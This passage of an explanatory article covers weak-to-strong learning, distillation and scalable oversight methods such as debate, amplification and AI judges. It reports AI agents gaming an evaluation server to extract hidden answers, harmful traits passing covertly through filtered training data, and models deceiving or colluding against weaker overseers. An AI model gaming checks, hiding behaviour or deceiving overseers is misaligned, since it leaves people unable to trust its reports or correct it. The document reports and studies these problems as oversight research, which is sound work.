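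The quality of the expert answers therefore limits how good the model can become. If the model already answers a question better than the expert did, SPIN pulls it back, like the toy student that started at 9.8. The method can still make better use of the answers than ordinary fine-tuning. An improved version by Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 51.6% to 57.1% in three rounds, compared with 54.5% for fine-tuning. This analysis doesn't cover Tool-R0 or R-Zero, which have no expert answers to imitate.

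### Averaging out many teachers' mistakes

A student can surpass its teachers if it has many of them and they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next move in games by human players rated no higher than a set limit. Models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

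The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its output. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model would play each move as often as the players in its data did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model could never beat the best of those players, assuming that each player is equally likely to supply any given move. Near a temperature of 0, the model almost always plays the move it rates most likely, which works like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of these mistakes.

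This explains how a student can learn by imitating its teachers and still surpass them. It matches their combined behaviour during training but departs from it when it plays. But a model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

A model can also learn more facts than any one of its teachers knows. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), simulated experts each knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 of these experts got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common.

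A model can also gain from specialists who mostly write about what they know, and it can combine facts from different people. If one expert knows that a company is based in Lyon and another knows that Lyon is in France, a model trained on both experts' writing may work out the company's country even though neither expert could.

Voting helps much less when the teachers share errors. Five models that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same public text, and often from each other's output, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Voting also can't supply a fact that every teacher lacks.

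### Going further in the teacher's direction

Instead of copying a single teacher, a student can exaggerate what makes the teacher different from an earlier model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, call their version of this idea ExOPD. It compares the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before distillation, and aims for

log P(student) = log P(teacher) + (λ − 1) × (log P(teacher) − log P(reference))

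with the resulting probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If λ is 1, this is ordinary distillation. If λ is greater than 1, the student aims past the teacher. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference model gives the right one a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 60%. With λ = 1.5, the student aims for about 69%. But if the teacher had moved towards the wrong answer, the student would exaggerate that too.

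Yang and colleagues made several teachers from one Qwen3-4B model, using reinforcement learning in a different subject for each, and then distilled them all back into the original model. Of the methods they tried, only ExOPD produced a single student that was better than every teacher, as measured by averages over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks.

These teachers were more advanced versions of the student, so the direction of improvement came from rewards in the student's own recent training. Surpassing them is therefore much easier than surpassing an unrelated and far more capable model. For a small student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the main result is only that ExOPD beats ordinary distillation.

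*RISE* (2026) uses the same idea without an outside teacher. The model trains on checkable rewards, and the system measures how its parameters changed. It then creates a teacher by extending the change:

teacher = old parameters + β × change, with β greater than 1

The student learns from this projected version of itself token by token. The rewards still provide all the evidence about which direction is better, so this method can speed up progress but can't correct a bad verifier.

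### Continuing without the teacher

A teacher can be the target for only part of training. It can train a student until the student sometimes succeeds, and a verifier can take over from there. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a student that overtook a much larger teacher. Its method, OPRD, schedules the strength of distillation over only the first 45 updates.

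On Knights and Knaves puzzles, a student with 0.6 billion parameters eventually passed the 64.5% pass@1 of its 8-billion-parameter teacher. With ordinary on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student improved, collapsed midway through training, and stayed below the teacher after recovering. The teacher was taken from step 105 of its own reinforcement learning, so 64.5% may not be the best it could have reached. Even so, the result shows that a teacher's level does not have to cap a smaller student.

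Other researchers have looked for the right time to remove the teacher. *RELAY* (2026) tracks the distillation loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher, and compares its average over successive periods:

relative progress = (earlier average − latest average) / earlier average

If progress stays below a set threshold for several comparisons in a row, the system removes the teacher and continues with rewards alone. The original proposal for Tool-R0 lacked an explicit rule like this. But the rule measures progress towards the teacher, which Hara and Hino's analysis shows may differ from progress on the task.

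*RetireOPD* (2026) removed a teacher at step 60, trained the student on rewards alone, and brought the same teacher back at step 90. The teacher's earlier benefit did not return during the rest of training. Perhaps the student had already learned most of what this teacher could offer, though one restart isn't enough to show that. A developer whose system stalls again might need a different teacher.

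The switch can also be gradual. Early in training, *SG-OPD* (2026) adds teacher-written answers that a verifier marks correct, and it gradually reduces their weight to zero. *GIFT* (2026) keeps the distillation weight constant but applies distillation to fewer and fewer tokens until only the reward remains.

The best-known example of a system surpassing its teachers comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

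DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but played Go worse.

Like AlphaProof after it, AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches, and it also learned from who won each game. Searching ahead usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen alone, so the search acted as a teacher that improved along with the network.

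Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules determine every legal move and every winner, so the verifier has no bias for the student to learn. A computer can also simulate the consequences of a move perfectly and play millions of games, using little compute for each. A player needs no facts beyond the rules, whereas a booking assistant depends on services that can change without warning.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

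A student can also pick up traits that nobody intended to teach. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the required format and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Before this training, the student chose the owl 12% of the time when asked for its favourite animal. Afterwards, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, although the teacher had given it only numbers. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

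More worrying traits passed on in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This teacher then wrote solutions to school-level math problems. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and used another model to remove any that showed signs of harmful intent. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful responses, including recommendations of murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

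A verifier that checks answers therefore offers little protection, since every answer in this training set was correct. Reading the data may not help either. Neither people nor a language model reliably found the traits in the filtered data, and models given the owl examples in their prompts, without being trained on them, did not develop the preference.

Students reliably acquired the animal preferences only from teachers with the same starting parameters or a closely matched base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably do so.

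Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's output, its parameters move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, whatever the data, except in rare cases where the two steps are exactly at right angles. The student therefore picks up some of what the teacher learned, even from data unrelated to it.

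The theorem covers only small steps, and the experiments used much simpler prompts than commercial training does. Some animal preferences also failed to transfer, for unknown reasons. But the condition that teacher and student share a starting model is often met in this field. The teachers in π-Play and *RetireOPD*, and Yang and colleagues' specialists, all come from the same model as the student.

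A teacher from another model family would probably avoid this problem, but it is often harder for students to imitate. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers first can reduce that mismatch, but Cloud and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning could make two different models similar enough for hidden traits to pass between them.

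## Overseeing a system when no stronger teacher exists

A stalled system can learn from a stronger one, but the most capable system has no stronger one to learn from. The people who oversee it may also know less than it does about the work they have to judge. If it writes a million lines of complicated code, they may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run. Scalable oversight means methods for judging and training systems whose work the overseer could not produce or fully check without help.

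An overseer may lack the knowledge to produce an answer, or the ability to judge one. Missing knowledge is often manageable, since the Lean kernel can check proofs that it could never find. It is more serious when the overseer can't judge answers. For example, a patient who reads two confident treatment plans may not know which is better, and training a model on the patient's verdicts would reward whichever plan sounds better.

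Researchers have trained strong systems on a weaker teacher's answers, hoping the student will outperform the teacher, and have tried to build a stronger teacher out of weaker parts. They have also worked out how much a judge can measure when it is no better than the system it judges.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model, so that they could study the problem before superhuman models existed. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. Their experiment has three steps:

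1. Fine-tune a small model on true answers. This is the weak teacher, which then labels new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the teacher's labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true answers, to estimate the best score the student could have reached.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (best score − teacher)

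A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as true answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran the experiment with open models, pairing teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with students of 7 to 9 billion. Over 15 language tasks, the teachers averaged 79.2%, the students trained on their labels 82.5%, and the students trained on true answers 86.3%. From these averages,

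PGR = (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2) = 3.3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.46

Before training, the students had averaged only 75.1%, so a student can start out worse at a task than its teacher and still overtake it. Burns and colleagues attribute this to how much the large student model has already learned from existing text. The labels mainly have to show it which task to do.

In Burns and colleagues' tests, students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker, and almost nothing when it was far weaker. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Developers use such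 predictions to train chatbots, so this was the task most like real oversight, and the method did worst on it.

Burns and colleagues greatly improved results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Because the student is then trained partly on its own predictions, the method should help only where its confident predictions are usually right.

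### Which of the teacher's mistakes a student copies

The teacher's labels include its mistakes, and training rewards the student for reproducing them. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data should end up imitating its teacher perfectly, for a PGR of zero. Students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires knowing the true answers.

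Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes survive in a simplified setting, where the student can only combine a fixed set of features. The teacher's error then splits into a part that those features can reproduce and a part that they can't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the rest:

student's error = error after training on true answers + reproducible part of teacher's error

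Suppose the teacher's mean squared error is 5, and the student's error would be 2 after training on true answers. If the student can reproduce only 1 of the teacher's 5 units of error, its own error is 3 and it beats its teacher. If it can reproduce 4, its error is 6 and it does worse. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore leave the same student with very different accuracy. A teacher that mislabels film reviews at random does little harm, because there is no pattern to learn. A teacher that labels every sarcastic review as positive does more harm, because a capable student can recognise sarcasm and will learn the rule.

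By this theory, a student that could represent everything would copy every mistake. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often. They suggest that large models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when training data is limited. Longer training might let the students learn those errors.

A developer also can't identify a good teacher from unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, the same teachers' labels and the same trained students, but different true answers. The student trained on the first teacher's labels does better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. A developer needs some true answers to tell which situation applies. Choosing among several teachers takes relatively few true answers, because the number needed depends mostly on how many teachers there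 are and how they differ, rather than on the size of the student. But the theory assumes a linear student, and the results don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model.

Goel and colleagues compared answers to individual questions. The student trained on weak labels was right on 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and a student trained on true answers got right, so it resisted most of these teacher mistakes. It was right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the student trained on true answers got wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that weak teachers also pass on knowledge the student lacks. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, because Burns and colleagues' versions of these tasks have only two possible answers. Still, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with their teacher's, and this pattern held, though much more weakly, after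 the team allowed for differences in accuracy.

A student can also end up worse than its teacher. *Weak-to-strong* training usually assumes that both models get the same kind of data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) dropped this assumption, and the student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 types of image corruption. In the theoretical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth, however much data the student gets.

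Burns and colleagues give two reasons why superhuman models may be harder for people to teach than these experiments suggest. First, such models will be very good at representing human behaviour, so they can easily learn to predict what a human marker would say. Second, today's large models were trained on many human-written answers to these tasks, so a few weak labels are enough to bring out what they learned, but no such text exists for superhuman work.

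### AI agents at work on the problem

In 2026, Anthropic had its own models work on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters, a student with 4 billion, and a set of chatbot replies to compare. The agents could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. A server scored their predictions against true answers hidden from the agents.

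Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, as question generators do in self-play, and made much less progress.

One of their methods, which scored 0.78, decides when a student should overrule its teacher by combining the large model's original prediction with the teacher's estimated reliability on similar examples. Suppose the large model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher picks B and is right 65% of the time on similar examples. By Bayes' rule, the weight for A is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. Reply A still has a 68% chance of being better, so the label should favour A.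 The student then trains on the corrected labels, and the process repeats.

With some further tuning, the best method worked on new kinds of task, reaching a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second method tested reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in programming. Applying a method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved its score by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the method used in that test as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the one that had scored 0.78. Its weak point was that the large model's original judgments gave too little information about which reply was better.

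The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one ignored the teacher and always chose the most common answer. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted true answers from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, which gave even legitimate methods many chances to fit the test, so the 0.97 result is probably too high.

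Every one of these scores also depended on true answers, so the agents had a reliable check on their results while they searched for a way to learn without a reliable teacher. Later agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had similar help, because people had already worked out how to measure the faults they were trying to fix. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that these agents reduced ten known faults, including deception and flattery, and that the best of their methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' methods might still work when nobody can grade the results, but there would be no score to show it.

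### Building a stronger teacher from weaker parts

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed another approach, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). An overseer answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. A new model then learns to answer the hard questions directly.

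Suppose an overseer can add only two numbers at a time but wants a model that can total long lists.

1. The overseer teaches a first model to add pairs.
2. Given a list of four numbers, the overseer splits it into two pairs, asks a copy of the model for each total, and adds the two replies. This is the amplification step, because the overseer and the copies together can do what none of them could do alone.
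3. A second model trains on many such lists and their totals until it can add four numbers without help. This is distillation.
4. The overseer uses copies of the second model to total lists of eight, and so on.

After ten rounds the model can add 1,024 numbers, though the overseer never adds more than two at a time. This is a self-improvement loop with a constructed teacher, which gets stronger each round because it contains copies of the latest student. AlphaGo Zero used search as its constructed teacher.

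The teacher adds work and organisation but no new facts, so it could not supply the hotel-booking service's new field name. Burns and colleagues note that methods of this kind also usually rely on some special structure in the problem, such as parts that can be solved separately. A sum has such parts, but it is much less clear how to split up the question of whether a novel is any good.

Mistakes may also build up from round to round. Say each round introduces a new mistake in 1% of its totals, either because the overseer slips or because the new model learns imperfectly. A total is then right only if both halves are right and nothing new goes wrong. After k rounds,

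accuracy = 0.99^(2^k − 1)

The chance of a correct answer is 99% after one round, 73% after five and almost zero after ten. The overseer could instead ask three copies of the model about each half of the question and take the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the error rate settles at about 1.1%, however many rounds follow. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, and then voting won't stop errors from building up.

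Burns and colleagues tested a simpler chain, in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one, without splitting up any problems. On chess puzzles, going through two intermediate models worked better than going directly from the smallest model to the largest. The chain helped only slightly on language tasks and didn't help at all on chatbot preferences. Several small steps can evidently lose less than one large step, but only on tasks where the size of the gap between models was the problem.

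### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different kind of constructed teacher in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's weakest claim.

The same list of 1,024 numbers shows how this saves work. Alice states the total, and Bob disputes it. Alice then states the totals of the two halves, and Bob chooses the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left. The judge checks that number against the list and checks ten additions along the way, instead of all 1,023. If Alice's total is wrong, then at every stage either at least one of her half totals is wrong or the two don't add up to the total she gave, so an honest Bob can always expose the mistake.

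Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems than it could solve alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that their proof allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. Later protocols work with realistic debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) takes one such protocol, which uses cross-examination, from earlier work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater reports a long computation step by step and gives a probability for each next result. The other accepts each probability or stops the debate to challenge it, and the judge has to settle only the challenged probability.

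But Bob may not be able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 plausible steps. Bob is sure the conclusion is false, but neither of them knows which step is wrong. If Bob has to name the bad step, he loses. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a way around this problem. Alice still breaks the problem into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice can then claim that one of his estimates is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the 1,000-step argument, Bob could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is only 37%, so the argument fails without Bob having to find the flaw. To save it, Alice would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong.

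Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument with 1,000 steps. The method is therefore useful only for arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates change slightly, a condition called stability. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments, but an honest Alice may be unable to prove a true one.

The experimental evidence is more modest than the theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites several studies as some evidence that debate helps certain limited model judges check other models' answers. It also cites a large mathematics training project with a similar arrangement, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised that criticism.

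Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of many abilities debate and judge. The debaters argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges made fewer mistakes, while the debaters' ability made little difference. This is encouraging if developers can improve the judge, but on another question set, better judges hardly helped. The experiments also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, although two advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge.

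### How much a weak judge can measure

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that drive self-improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. Where no formal verifier exists, developers often use another model to evaluate the work.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how far such opinions can replace true marks in measuring a model's accuracy. A judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it is biased. The usual remedy is to get true marks for a small sample and use them to estimate the bias. Suppose the judge approves 85% of a large batch of answers. In a small sample, it approves 84%, but experts approve only 78%. The judge's approval rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large batch is 79%.

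Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong marks, no unbiased method can make each true mark worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

true marks without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right about the model's answers no more often than the model is right about the questions. The formula then gives at most 2. If a developer needs 1,000 expert marks without a judge, even a perfect use of the judge leaves at least 500 to collect.

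The saving is usually smaller. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge wrongly rejects 50 good answers and wrongly accepts 50 bad ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.2, so each true mark is worth about 1.25 marks without the judge. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't help.

A judge can even rank better models lower. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 and 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although B is better. Training on these marks would push both models back towards the judge, much as a biased verifier pulls a student towards its own centre.

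Tests on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, supported this limit. Leading models used as right-or-wrong judges more than doubled the value of the true marks only when they marked a much weaker model. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped, but the factor stayed below two when the judge marked a stronger model.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, so a weak judge can still be useful when this generation-verification gap is large. The limit also loosens if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the maximum factor rises from two to four. The theorem is about measuring an average score, so it doesn't rule out training on a weak judge's marks, which can help for a while. But without enough true marks, a developer may not notice when the training stops helping, and for superhuman work there may be nobody who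 can supply them.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it judges. To measure this, Goel and colleagues start from how often two models agree and subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

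In one study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Preventing a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to make the marks fair.

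The problem may also get worse as models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Majority votes would then correct fewer mistakes, so this matters for amplification as well as for judging. However, the study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and it shows only a correlation. Testing whether similarity causes the bias would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

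### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how quickly oversight fails as the overseer falls behind. They treat oversight as a game between the two and describe each side's skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where the gap is the other system's rating in that game minus the overseer's. At a gap of 400 points, the overseer wins one game in 11. A model's skill at overseeing can grow at a different rate from its general ability, so they measured the two separately.

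They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies their formula to a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, assuming that the skill of both the overseer and the system it oversees rises in line with general ability.

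| Steps in the chain | Success if overseeing is easier than evading (%) | Success if both are equally hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 57.7 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 1.7 |

In the middle column, the game favours the overseer, with a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Splitting a large gap into smaller steps then helps at first, until the risk of failing at one of them outweighs the benefit. Without the advantage, every extra step makes things worse.

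Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in their own games across the same 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which players work out which of them is lying), and 10.0% for spotting a deliberate flaw in a computer program. The debate figure is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The chances were generally lower for larger gaps.

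The team did not run the chains, so these figures are forecasts from fitted lines. In the programming games it did run, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% depends heavily on trends continuing among stronger models. The models also behaved deceptively only because the team prompted them to. The figures are too uncertain to use as estimates of real risk, but developers can use the method to measure whether overseers or the systems they oversee gain more from each increase in ability.

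### Whether a ceiling could make a system safer

If oversight gets harder as the gap between a system and its overseer grows, a system that never surpassed its overseer might be easier to oversee. Engels and colleagues' results suggest this, though they don't propose such a limit. Some plans for AI safety also rely on keeping the gap small. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one in which each generation of AI helps people align the next, or make its aims match what people intend. The hope is that each generation will be capable enough to help if the next is only slightly stronger. The plan limits how much stronger each generation is than the last, but not how strong the systems eventually become, and it fails if the first system secretly pursues aims of its own.

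Burns and colleagues regard it as a failure if imitating the overseer limits what the student can do. They want the student to learn what its overseer intends without learning the overseer's mistakes. A model trained to match human judgments may instead learn to say what a human would say, even when it could give a more accurate answer. Such a model will approve a program it can detect is dangerous if it predicts that its overseer would approve it.

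Capping a model's answers in this way might not cap its abilities. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the large models had acquired most of their knowledge before the weak teacher labelled anything. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero but could still know far more than its answers showed.
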